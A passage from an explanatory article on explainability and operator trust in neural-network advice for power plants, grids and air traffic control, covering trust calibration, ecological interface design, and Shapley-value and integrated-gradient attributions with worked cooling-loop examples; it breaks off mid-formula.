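# Explainability, operator trust in neural network decisions, and physically grounded outputs as a substitute for explanations

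## Operators, trust and the kinds of explanation

Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand why an automated system gave a particular output. It became a concern in power plants, electricity grids and air traffic control when engineers began to build advisory systems from neural networks. These are computer models that learn their behaviour by fitting many adjustable numbers to example data, whereas older automation followed rules written by engineers. Operators, who receive the advice, are trained staff who supervise a technical system in real time and can override its automation. Reactor operators, grid dispatchers, air traffic controllers and spacecraft controllers are all operators in this sense, and weather forecasters do closely related work.

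Such advice is becoming common. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 US nuclear reactors had been able to bring AI into their operations that year, and that most had done so (quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI*, 2026). *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is paying for tools that support grid operators in real time. Some of these systems only look up information, but others recommend actions, which raises the harder problem of trust.

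An operator who receives a recommendation can accept it, reject it, change it or take over by hand. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, rank this work by how much it demands of the person. In handover, the person only has to take control when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person has to spot a bad output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding level, which they call synergy, requires the person to correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, so that the person and the AI together can do better than either would alone.

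*Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) points out that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort, must explain failures to tenants and regulators, and will switch off a system they do not trust. For critical infrastructure, *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) accepts greater autonomy only where a person can monitor the system, interrupt it and regain control in time. But the authority to interrupt is useful only if that person can tell when to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

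### Why the network's own numbers do not help

Operators think in domain variables, the quantities they use to describe and control their system, such as temperature, flow, voltage and separation distance. They also work within limits on these quantities. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) notes, for example, that advice to a grid operator has to respect voltage limits and the thermal ratings of equipment.

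A network may take in domain variables and give one out, but the values it computes in between need not be domain variables. In a simple network each layer computes a list of numbers h = f(Wx + b), where x is the list from the previous layer, W and b are the numbers that training adjusts, and f is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. One entry of h might be 0.8 times the flow reading, minus 1.3 times the inlet temperature, plus a little of the pump vibration. The next layer mixes hundreds of such entries. Training changes W and b to reduce the error of the final output, and nothing in that procedure pushes any single entry to match a quantity that engineers have named. The order of the entries is also arbitrary, because the output stays the same if the entries are shuffled and the weights are shuffled to match.

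Familiar quantities may still be recoverable from a network's internal values, though reading them can take purpose-built tools. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems*, trained language models to issue commands for a simulated reactor, a simulated turbine and a small physical generator. They fitted separate statistical models, known as probes, to recover the requested reactor or turbine power from the language models' internal values. From about 60 percent of the way through the layers, the probes recovered this target almost perfectly (R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit).

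An operator who read the reactor target from a model's internal values would also have had no way to tell how the model used it. In one model, shifting the target by 1 percent lowered the probability of the original command about as much as hiding the target. In another, built on a different base model, the same shift had roughly a third of the effect of hiding it (both on a logarithmic scale).

### Trust and its three bases

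Operators cannot follow every step of a complex system, so trust has to guide their use of it. The standard account of trust is *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by the engineers Lee and See of research on trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person faces uncertainty and stands to lose if things go wrong. The agent can be a person or a machine. Trust in this sense is an attitude, so it differs from reliance, which is a behaviour. For example, an operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it.

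Lee and See give trust in automation three bases:

- **Performance** is how well the system works: its reliability, its predictability, its record at the task in hand.
- **Process** is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation.
- **Purpose** is what its designers built it for, and whether the present use falls within that intent.

People use one basis of trust to infer another. An operator who understands the algorithm can estimate how it will perform in untried conditions, and one who has watched it perform for years forms a view of how it works. Lee and See infer from studies of trust between people that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one. Neural networks fit this scheme poorly because operators can understand little of how they work, which leaves almost no process basis for trust. Much of the dispute about explainability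 is over whether something must fill that gap or whether performance and purpose are enough.

Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, apply the same definition and bases of trust to AI in nuclear plants. They add that nobody has yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear operation affect trust in language models. Most of the studies behind the general theory used simplified simulations, so applying it to a real control room is partly extrapolation.

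### Why more trust is not the aim

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability in the case at hand. Poorly calibrated trust can lead to over-reliance, which is following the system's advice when it is wrong, or under-reliance, which is rejecting the advice when it is right. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

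Raising trust across the board is a poor remedy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a network gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong, and an operator who can't tell them apart follows 80 percent. On average the operator follows 8 wrong recommendations and rejects 18 right ones. If the operator is persuaded to follow 90 percent, they follow 9 wrong recommendations and reject 9 right ones. If they follow every recommendation, they follow all 10 wrong ones and reject no right ones. There are fewer errors in total, but the operator now contributes nothing, and the remaining errors may include the event the operator is there to catch. Both kinds of error fall only if the operator gets better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

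That ability depends on more than the average level of trust. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and "specificity" for whether it attaches to a particular function or moment. An operator who trusts a network equally during steady running and start-up may have the right average level of trust but the wrong level in both conditions. Even well-calibrated trust will not prevent all over-reliance, since it can be sensible to rely on a good but imperfect aid and accept that it will sometimes mislead.

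Trust is also easy to raise for bad reasons. In one study in the review, pilots became more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". The same caution applies to explanations and to physical predictions, because a precise figure in degrees is also concrete and persuasive.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to the whole calibration framework on other grounds. Calibration compares trust with actual trustworthiness, which requires that someone can tell which advice was correct and that the goals and options stay fixed while the person decides. They accept calibration for well-defined problems, such as keeping a pipe below a temperature limit, and reject it for open-ended ones. Their objection is a serious one for deciding which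 districts lose power in a grid emergency, because that problem is less well defined.

### Taking over from a system one has only watched

Calibrated trust is of little use if an operator who rightly rejects the advice cannot then run the plant. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described this problem for process industries and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*. The designer automates what can be automated and leaves the rest to a person, who must watch the machine and step in when it fails. But manual skill decays without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After months of monitoring, an experienced operator can end up controlling the process like an inexperienced one. Operators are also likely to have to take over when something is already wrong and running the plant takes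 more skill than usual.

Automation also leaves operators knowing less about the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation and acts on minimal information. Automation can make this worse by compensating for a fault as it develops, which hides the trend until it is beyond control.

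Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that people can keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for only about half an hour. In later studies reviewed by Lee and See, however, people whose only job was to monitor the automation caught almost all its failures. Detection suffered, including among experienced pilots, when they also had other tasks and the automation was highly reliable. In one simulation, ten minutes of manual control substantially improved the detection of later failures, which suggests that practice provides some of the benefit people often expect from explanations.

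Bainbridge argued that if engineers install a computer because it decides faster and on more variables than a person can, the person cannot verify in real time that its decisions are correct, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough, even judging acceptability becomes "an impossible task". Bainbridge concluded that if operators must still monitor the details, the computer must use methods and criteria they can follow, at a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Explanations matter when the operator has at least a few minutes to think. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response.

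### Two kinds of explanation

There are two broad ways to give operators something they can follow. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, is simple or structured enough that a person can trace how it computes its output. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a complex network's output, produced by a separate method after training. The building-operation paper treats either as acceptable. Tracing an interpretable model shows how it actually reached its output, but its simplicity may make it less accurate, and Lee and See left open when a simpler, less capable system would be the better choice. A post-hoc explanation leaves the network's full capability intact but may not match what the network computed.

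### A cooling loop and three displays

A worked example, with illustrative numbers, makes the alternatives concrete. A loop of pressurised water carries 50 MW of heat away from a plant. The water enters at 280 °C and flows at 250 kg/s, and its heat capacity is 5.0 kJ/(kg·K), meaning that each kilogram takes up 5.0 kJ for every degree it warms. In steady conditions the heat removed equals flow times heat capacity times temperature rise:

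50,000 kW = 250 kg/s × 5.0 kJ/(kg·K) × (T_out − 280 °C)

The temperature therefore rises by 40 degrees, and the water leaves at 320 °C, below the limit of 330 °C. A neural network that monitors the loop recommends a 10 percent cut in power. The operator might see this recommendation in any of three forms.

| Display | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Bare advice | Cut power by 10 percent. |
| Advice with a ranking of inputs | Cut power by 10 percent. Share of credit: coolant flow 46%, outlet temperature 31%, pump vibration 14%, inlet temperature 9%. |
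| Advice with predicted temperatures | Cut power by 10 percent. Predicted outlet temperature: 316 °C with the cut, 320 °C without it. Limit: 330 °C. |

An operator who gets the advice alone can judge it only by the network's track record. The ranking is a feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that assigns each input a contribution to the output. It directs the operator's attention to the flow meter but does not show the direction of the problem or the effect of the cut.

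The predicted temperatures are physically grounded outputs, meaning quantities with units that the operator can compare with measurements, limits or physical law. A one-line calculation is enough here. At 45 MW the rise is 36 degrees, so the outlet should reach 316 °C if flow and inlet temperature hold steady, and a thermometer will show whether it does once the loop settles. But these figures don't explain the recommended power cut, since the water would stay ten degrees below the limit without it. The recommendation may equally be a mistake or a response to early signs of a failing pump, because at full power a fall in flow to 200 kg/s would bring the outlet to the 330 °C limit.

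Lee and colleagues' system provides a display of this last sort. For each reactor command, it also displays the expected final fuel temperature and minimum coolant temperature. Over 4,500 requests, these differed from a simulation of the same command by an average of 0.39 °C and 0.08 °C respectively. This is close agreement with the simulator that supplied the training records, not with a working reactor. The accompanying prose was much less informative, with a closing assessment that was identical in all 4,500 responses.

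There are four views on what the operator of the cooling loop needs. The first is that nobody should trust a decision that cannot be expressed in the operator's own variables. The second is that the operator needs an account of how the network reached its answer, so that they can notice bad reasoning. The third is that a good enough test record under the relevant conditions justifies relying on the network, whether or not anyone understands how it works. The fourth is that the network should output physical quantities, which the operator can check without knowing how the network produced them.

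## The case that decisions must be stated in the operator's own variables

Operators are in the control room partly to catch the mistakes of the systems they supervise. The view that a network's decisions must be stated in domain variables starts from this duty. Its strongest version is a short deductive argument:

1. An operator should trust a system's decisions only if the operator can spot a wrong one in time to prevent harm.
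2. Operators can spot a wrong decision only by comparing it with what they know of the plant.
3. They know the plant through domain variables.
4. They cannot make the comparison if the decision has no translation into domain variables.

Operators therefore should not trust a decision that has no such translation. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. Premise 4 is hard to dispute. Premise 1 is a norm, and people who think a good test record is enough will reject it. Premises 2 and 3 are factual claims about how people detect errors and what they know, and both are too strong as they stand.

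The conclusion about what operators should do is easy to confuse with a prediction about what they will do. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* makes both kinds of claim. It predicts that facility managers will switch off a system they distrust, and it argues that a manager who cannot understand a decision cannot override it with confidence. Both claims come from experience on two Austrian research projects, and the authors say they used no formal empirical method.

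A survey can test the prediction that operators will accept a system, but acceptance can be misplaced, as it was aboard the *Royal Majesty*. Support for the claim that decisions must be stated in the operator's own variables has to come from experiments in which operators catch more errors when they can compare the system's output with the physics of the plant.

### Content, grounds and consequences

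A decision's content is the action. Its grounds are the reasons for the action, and its expected consequences are what will happen if the operator carries it out. In the cooling loop described earlier, the content is a 10 percent cut in power, the grounds might be a fall in coolant flow, and the expected consequence is an outlet temperature of 316 °C.

The content of a decision is nearly always physical already, because plant equipment accepts only physical commands. A valve needs a position, a generator needs an output in megawatts, and an aircraft needs a heading. The main exceptions are outputs meant for people, such as an anomaly score of 0.87, which has no units and doesn't indicate what is wrong or what to do. The argument therefore matters mainly for the grounds and consequences of most decisions, rather than their content, however opaque the network.

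*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype assistant for grid operators. One panel warns of an overloaded line, and another recommends an action, such as reducing generator 2 by 3 MW, with indicators of its expected impact. Both panels use terms that grid operators use every day, but a warning displayed beside a recommendation may not be what led the network to recommend it.

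Consequences and grounds expose different mistakes. A predicted temperature exposes an action that would break a limit, while stated grounds can expose an action based on bad data. Suppose the flow meter in the cooling loop sticks at 200 kg/s while the true flow is still 250 kg/s, and the network recommends a power cut on the grounds that flow has fallen. At 50 MW, a flow of 200 kg/s would warm the water by

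50,000 kW ÷ (200 kg/s × 5.0 kJ/(kg·K)) = 50 degrees

and the outlet would settle at 330 °C. The outlet thermometer still reads 320 °C. An operator who knows the stated grounds can see that the two readings do not fit together and suspect the meter. One who is simply told to cut power has no particular reason to look.

The word "why" is ambiguous. Someone who asks why the power should be cut may want to know what the cut is for, or what led the network to recommend it. An engineer can answer the first question in domain variables (to keep the outlet below 330 °C) without knowing anything about the network. The answer to the second depends on internal values that combine many readings, and it may be impossible to state briefly in domain variables.

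A strict version of the argument requires that translation anyway. A more modest version requires stating only the action's expected consequences and the plant readings that support it, because the operator can check those. This version is easier to satisfy, and the research on control-room displays is more directly relevant to it.

### The abstraction hierarchy

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced ecological interface design, a method for designing operators' displays, around 1989, long before neural networks reached control rooms. According to *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014), they wanted to help operators in process plants cope with complexity and with events that the automation's designers had not anticipated. Operators can deal with a foreseen fault by following a procedure. When no procedure fits, they have to reason from how the plant works, and the display should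 give them the information they need to do so.

Rasmussen set out this material as an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same plant at five levels. The cooling loop would look like this:

| Level | In the cooling loop |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Carry away 50 MW and keep the outlet below 330 °C |
| Abstract function | Balances of mass and energy |
| Generalised function | Circulation of water, transfer of heat |
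| Physical function | Pump speeds, valve positions and the state of each component |
| Physical form | Where the components are and what they look like |

Operators can move up the hierarchy to find out why something is done and down to find out how. For example, the pump runs to circulate water, and the water circulates to remove heat as fast as it arrives. A conventional display, modelled on a piping diagram, mostly shows pumps and valves. Vicente, Christoffersen and Pereklita (1995) state in *Supporting operator problem solving through ecological interface design* that a display should present the plant's functional properties as well as its physical ones.

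The standard test bed is DURESS, a simulated plant in which the operator must supply warm water from two reservoirs. *What does an ecological interface look like* (2018) explains that Vicente organised the plant's display around mass and energy balances. It also describes a flight display by Amelink and colleagues that was inspired by autopilots that work with an aircraft's potential and kinetic energy.

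A small example with invented numbers shows what a balance adds. Water enters a tank at 8 kg/s and leaves at 6 kg/s, and the tank has a floor area of 2 m². Each cubic metre of water has a mass of 1,000 kg, so the level should rise at

(8 − 6) kg/s ÷ (1,000 kg/m³ × 2 m²) = 0.001 m/s

or 6 cm a minute. If the level stays flat, either 2 kg/s is leaking out or an instrument is wrong. All three readings may be within their normal ranges, so an operator who checks them one at a time will find nothing amiss. A display that draws inflow, outflow and level as parts of one balance makes the discrepancy visible.

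### What the display experiments found

Vicente (1992), in *Memory recall in a process control system*, compared two displays of a thermal-hydraulic process. One showed only the physical state of the components, and the other also showed functional variables. Experts and novices watched the process run normally, develop a fault or behave in ways that broke physical law. They then recalled its final state and diagnosed what had happened. Their diagnoses were better with the functional variables.

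The advantage also appeared in a six-month study, *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*. People operated a later version of DURESS through start-up, tuning, shutdown and a series of routine and unusual faults. One group had an ecological display and the other had a piping diagram, and the groups swapped displays at the end. Overall, people detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them faster with the ecological display, although individuals differed substantially.

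Simulated tanks are quite different from a power station, and Lau and Jamieson acknowledged in *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor* that there was little evidence from industrial settings. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) then ran a much more realistic test, reported in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*. They tested six licensed crews from a boiling water reactor in a full-scope simulator of the same plant. They compared three displays: a computerised version of the plant's original panels, an improved version with some added graphics and trends, and a set of ecological displays. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern only the turbine operators.

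Each crew worked through six scenarios, three of which plant procedures could resolve. Each scenario had a detection phase of five to ten minutes before the first alarm, then a longer phase in which the crew dealt with the disturbance. A process expert awarded up to three points for each task expected of the crew, and the researchers adjusted the scores statistically for workload.

The ecological displays had a marked advantage only before the first alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered, which was one of the four combinations of scenario and phase. Theory had also predicted an advantage after the alarm in those scenarios, but none appeared. The interaction between display, scenario and phase was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in scores. The type of display had no significant effect on its own (p = 0.41).

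This benefit was narrow and measured on six crews, but it occurred in unanticipated events that had not yet set off an alarm. These events matter most to the argument because a human supervisor is supposed to notice them. The experiment supports the claim that operators catch more problems when they can compare readings with the physics of the plant, but not that this is the only way they can catch them. It also did not involve a neural network, so applying the result to a network's advice requires a further inference.

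The experiments also complicate premise 3. All the displays used domain variables, including the less effective ones. The better displays also showed the relations between the variables, but their graphics differed too, so the relations may not explain all of the improvement. A network could support its advice with a list of forty sensor readings, each in proper units, and the operator might still be unable to tell whether the advice was wrong.

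Seeing these relations on a screen is also different from learning them. In *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, 16 novices learned to detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft in a simplified simulation, either with an ecological display or by instruction. The groups' overall performance in the final sessions did not differ significantly, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

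### What operators say they need

Air traffic controllers already use software that predicts conflicts, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, so their habits are a useful guide. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also recorded discussions, averaging about an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts flagged by a tool were never conflicts. Another put a tool's accuracy at 90 percent and described watching it more carefully in situations where it had been wrong before.

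Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge of where a tool is reliable its "trust contours". The controllers acquired it by using the tools and discussing them with colleagues. The study partly supports the domain-variables argument, because a conflict alert is a claim about the distance between aircraft, which a controller can check against the radar. But the controllers' caution came from experience of the tool's failures, and premise 2 leaves out that knowledge if "the plant" means only the aircraft. The researchers still expect explanations to be critically important for future AI agents, because controllers will need to connect an agent's behaviour with the circumstances that produce it.

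In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) asked mariners to rate an explanation stated in the mariners' own variables. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents saw chart and radar images of ships on a possible collision course and described what they would do. They then saw the images again with a simulated assistant's decision and importance scores for speed and rudder.

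The respondents found the output easy to understand, with a mean of 4.1 out of 5. They were neutral on positive statements about trust (median 3), and most did not change what they had intended to do (median 2). They had little reason to, since the assistant was always right and their own decisions generally matched the expected ones. The survey cannot show whether the explanation affected trust, because respondents rated trust only after seeing it. It also cannot show whether these mariners would have noticed a wrong recommendation, because they were never shown one. Their written comments included worries about faulty sensors, GPS spoofing and junior officers who stop judging traffic for themselves.

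Grid operators have similar worries. In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) collected questionnaires from 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators saw automation as essential for balancing an increasingly volatile power system, but they were concerned about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Past experience with outdated systems and too many tools made them more hesitant. Stating a recommendation in megawatts would not by itself remove any of these concerns.

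The clearest support for using domain variables comes from process plants. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from a European research consortium, reports that operators think about causal relations between process parameters, whereas feature attributions often rest on correlations. Operators who tried a forecasting dashboard for a mineral plant found an overview of sensor trends more useful than a list of available models. However, power-plant operators who tried a fault-finding dashboard rated feature importance as its most helpful part, because it could guide a field operator to the problem. They also valued seeing the expected signal beside the actual one, a comparison they previously had to make by hand.

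Mussi and colleagues take a milder position than the strict argument. Their paper is a perspective piece informed by a workshop with two grid operators, two railways and Portugal's air navigation service, so it reflects expert judgement and does not measure what operators want. They suggest that staff who make real-time decisions may not need to understand the algorithms, as long as the resulting actions are safe. They also distinguish explanation, which gives the reasons for a past action, from transparency, which shows the current state of the process. They concede that there is little evidence so far on whether more transparency improves operators' performance.

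These studies give little support to the prediction that operators will refuse to use a system whose reasoning they cannot follow. Controllers have learned where their conflict tools fail, and they use them daily. However, none of these studies tested the most extreme case, in which operators receive advice that contains no domain variables.

### Other ways to catch an error

According to premise 2, operators can find a wrong decision only by comparing it with what they know of the plant. The controllers' experience suggests one exception, because they can learn from a tool's past failures to be wary of its next output. Independent protection is another exception. On the railways that Mussi and colleagues describe, the signalling works separately from any AI that reschedules trains. A bad schedule may delay thousands of passengers, but the signals prevent it from creating danger. Building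 controls likewise have interlocks that block dangerous states regardless of the commands given.

Independent protection still depends on the comparison, but the operator no longer has to make it. An engineer who sets an alarm at 330 °C decides in advance which value of a domain variable is unacceptable, and the alarm applies that decision later. Such protection also misses many bad decisions. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* gives the example of a controller that heats and cools a building at the same time, which wastes energy irrecoverably but may not break any limit.

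An operator can also test a recommendation on a separate simulator. According to Mussi and colleagues, grid engineers already work out remedies by hand and check them in simulation. They could check a network's advice the same way. Only the decision itself has to be stated in physical terms. The engineer enters the 3 MW reduction, and the simulator calculates the new load on each line. The network supplies neither reasons nor consequences, but the operator can still get the consequences in domain variables from a simulator with its own history of use. This is a serious objection to the strict version of the argument, but it leaves the modest version mostly intact.

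Time limits how much an operator can check by simulation. Mussi and colleagues define the last time to decide as the deadline minus the time the action takes to have an effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect in 20 minutes and a generator takes 12 minutes to respond, the operator has 8 minutes to run the simulation and decide. A successful run would show only that the recommended action works. To learn whether another action would work better, the operator has to simulate that one too, and a large grid has a great many possible actions.

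### Teaching operators new concepts

Premise 3 treats the operator's vocabulary as fixed, but people can learn new concepts, possibly even from a neural network. The best-known demonstration comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human examples. They looked for patterns in its internal values that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They kept a pattern only if another network improved after training on positions that exemplified it, and if the pattern was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

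Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that exemplified the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried a new set of positions. All four did better on the new set. They learned from examples, without a definition in existing chess terms. The study had only four participants and no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, the result is evidence that experts can understand a concept they have no words for.

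A grandmaster can study a position at leisure, but a grid operator may have only eight minutes in an emergency, so operators would have to learn new concepts during training between emergencies. In the study by Lau and colleagues, reactor crews had about seven hours of training before their first scenario, which was enough for the ecological displays to show an advantage. But those displays used quantities the crews already understood, and a wholly new concept would probably take longer to learn. It would also need many examples. AlphaZero can generate as many chess positions as a teacher wants, but real plants have few serious faults, so engineers would have to rely on simulated ones. Retraining the network might also change the concept, and operators would then have to learn it again.

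The chess study is also limited as a model for supervision because it counted the grandmasters' answers as correct when they matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measured how well the players had learned to agree with it. That is a sensible goal for someone learning from a stronger player, but an operator has to know when to disagree. Someone who has learned a concept only from the network's own examples has no independent way to tell when the network is misapplying it. A new concept can help an operator catch errors only if it is tied to something the operator can measure, as the mass balance ties flow meters to the level in the tank.

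## The case for showing how the network reached its answer

The plant readings displayed beside a recommendation may not be the ones that determined it. Some researchers therefore think nobody should trust a network without some way to see how it reached its answer. Their best argument is that a network can give right answers for a bad reason during testing, then fail in conditions the tests did not cover.

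*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model trained on patient data that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without it. The pattern was real, because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld that treatment from asthmatic patients and made the prediction false. Testing the model on more patients treated the same way would not have exposed the problem. Anyone who could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have had reason to ask why.

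The same thing could happen in a power plant. Suppose operators have always reduced power when a pump vibrated heavily, so the records contain no pump failures at high vibration. A network trained on those records may learn that heavy vibration is safe. Its predictions stay accurate while operators keep intervening, but fail once operators leave the decision to the network.

### One word for several aims

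Lipton found that researchers use "interpretability" for several aims that are not always compatible. For a network used in a control room, different people would have different aims. A plant manager wants confidence that the network will perform as well in the plant as it did in testing. An engineer investigating a fault hopes to find clues to its cause in the patterns the network has learned, although training rewards only correlations. A utility that buys a network trained elsewhere wants to know whether it will work on the utility's equipment. The operator wants information to combine with what they already know, and a regulator wants grounds on which someone could contest the decision.

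An explanation can help one of these people without helping the others. For example, showing the operator three past incidents that the network treats as similar may help the operator, but it reveals little about how the network computes its output.

Lipton also points out that if trust means only confidence in good performance, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and an interpretation adds nothing. But people may also care which cases the model gets wrong. Supervision is still useful if the model fails on cases that people find easy, whereas handing over control loses nothing if it fails only where a person would too.

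### Causes, contrasts and models a person can follow

People who want access to a network's reasoning disagree about what that means. One view is that an explanation must identify what inside the model produced the output. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) calls an explanation introspective if it comes from the process that made the decision and keeps a meaning people can understand. A printout of every weight and internal value would be accurate, but nobody could use it. The earlier experiment that shifted the reactor target inside a language model also falls short, because it showed that the model used the value but not how.

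Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a causal chain alone is not an explanation. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. According to this research, people rarely want every cause of an event. They ask why one thing happened rather than another, and expect to hear one or two causes. They also find statistics unsatisfying without a cause to explain them.

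Miller uses "foil" for the alternative that did not happen. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) states the requirement more precisely: the answer must cite a cause of the actual event that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Suppose the operator of the cooling loop asks why the network recommends a power cut rather than steady running. "Coolant flow is falling" is a good answer. It would not explain why the network recommends a power cut rather than starting the standby pump, because falling flow is equally a reason to start the pump. A good answer to that question might be that the standby pump is out for maintenance.

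A contrastive explanation only has to cover the differences between the network's decision and an alternative, called the foil, but the explainer has to know which foil the person has in mind. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes the choice of foil as still debated, even for explanations between people. The foil is easier to identify in a control room, because it will often be the written procedure or the action the operator was about to take.

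*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the philosopher Ruben's objection to contrastive theories, that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts without special treatment. A more practical worry for a display designer is that Miller's survey concentrates on everyday explanation. Reactor operators have studied the causal structure of their plant and may want a fuller account than a layperson would.

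Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that engineers should start with inherently interpretable models, such as a formula with few terms that respects known physics, instead of explaining opaque ones.

Rudin argues that the usual objection to such models, that they are less accurate, is often untrue when the data consist of meaningful variables. She cites a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the results let the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models the team found used few variables, each with a clear meaning. This is encouraging for control rooms, where most data are named sensor readings, but less so for forecasts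 from satellite images, since Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains in computer vision.

Lipton adds that a person can follow a whole model, whatever its type, only if it is small enough to work through in a reasonable time. A long rule list may therefore be harder to follow than a compact network.

### How Shapley values divide the credit

Many engineers keep the opaque network and add a feature attribution, often one based on Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a neural network, they divide the output among the inputs.

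Suppose a network rates the risk that the cooling loop will exceed its temperature limit, using only coolant flow and inlet temperature. Its score is 0.10 with neither reading, 0.40 with flow alone, 0.20 with inlet temperature alone, and 0.70 with both. The credit for each reading depends on which one is added first, so the method averages each reading's credit over both orders.

| Order of arrival | Credit to flow | Credit to inlet temperature |
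|---|---|---|
| Flow first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
| Temperature first | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The general formula for the credit φ of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S ranges over every group of inputs without i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and f(S) is the score from those inputs alone. The last bracket is the change in the score when i joins the group. The first bracket is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. This share is always one half when there are two inputs, so flow gets ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.40.

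The two credits add up to 0.60, the rise from 0.10 to 0.70. Flow alone accounts for 0.30 of this rise and temperature alone for 0.10. The other 0.20 appears only when the network has both readings, and the method splits it equally between them.

An operator who reads "flow 0.40, inlet temperature 0.20" learns which instruments to look at, but not whether 0.70 is the right score. A false reading from a stuck flow meter would get the same credit as a true one, and the credits add up to the score even if the network is badly trained. Flow's 0.40 comes from comparing the score with and without the flow reading, so the operator can't tell from it how far the score would fall if flow rose by 10 kg/s, let alone what the outlet temperature will be in five minutes.

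Sheh and Monteath distinguish identifying which inputs a system used from showing how it used them. Rudin illustrates the difference with a photograph of a dog. A map of the regions supporting the label "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

SHAP, the best-known method for applying Shapley values to machine learning, has to approximate them because 53 inputs form 2⁵³ possible groups, about nine million billion, which is too many to try. Most networks also cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP typically substitutes readings from other occasions. In a physical plant, this can create impossible states, such as full power with half the flow and an unchanged outlet temperature. The credit each input receives then depends partly on how the network responds to conditions that could never occur. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural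 networks*, add that when inputs are correlated, several attributions can fit the network's behaviour equally well.

### When attribution methods disagree

Integrated gradients, another common method, starts from a baseline set of readings x′ and moves all of them together in a straight line to the current readings x. Along the way it adds up how steeply the output F responds to each input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

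The two methods can disagree even when neither makes a mistake. Let a and b be how far flow and inlet temperature have moved from their baselines (0) to their current values (1), and suppose the network computes

F = 0.10 + 0.30a + 0.10b + 0.20ab²

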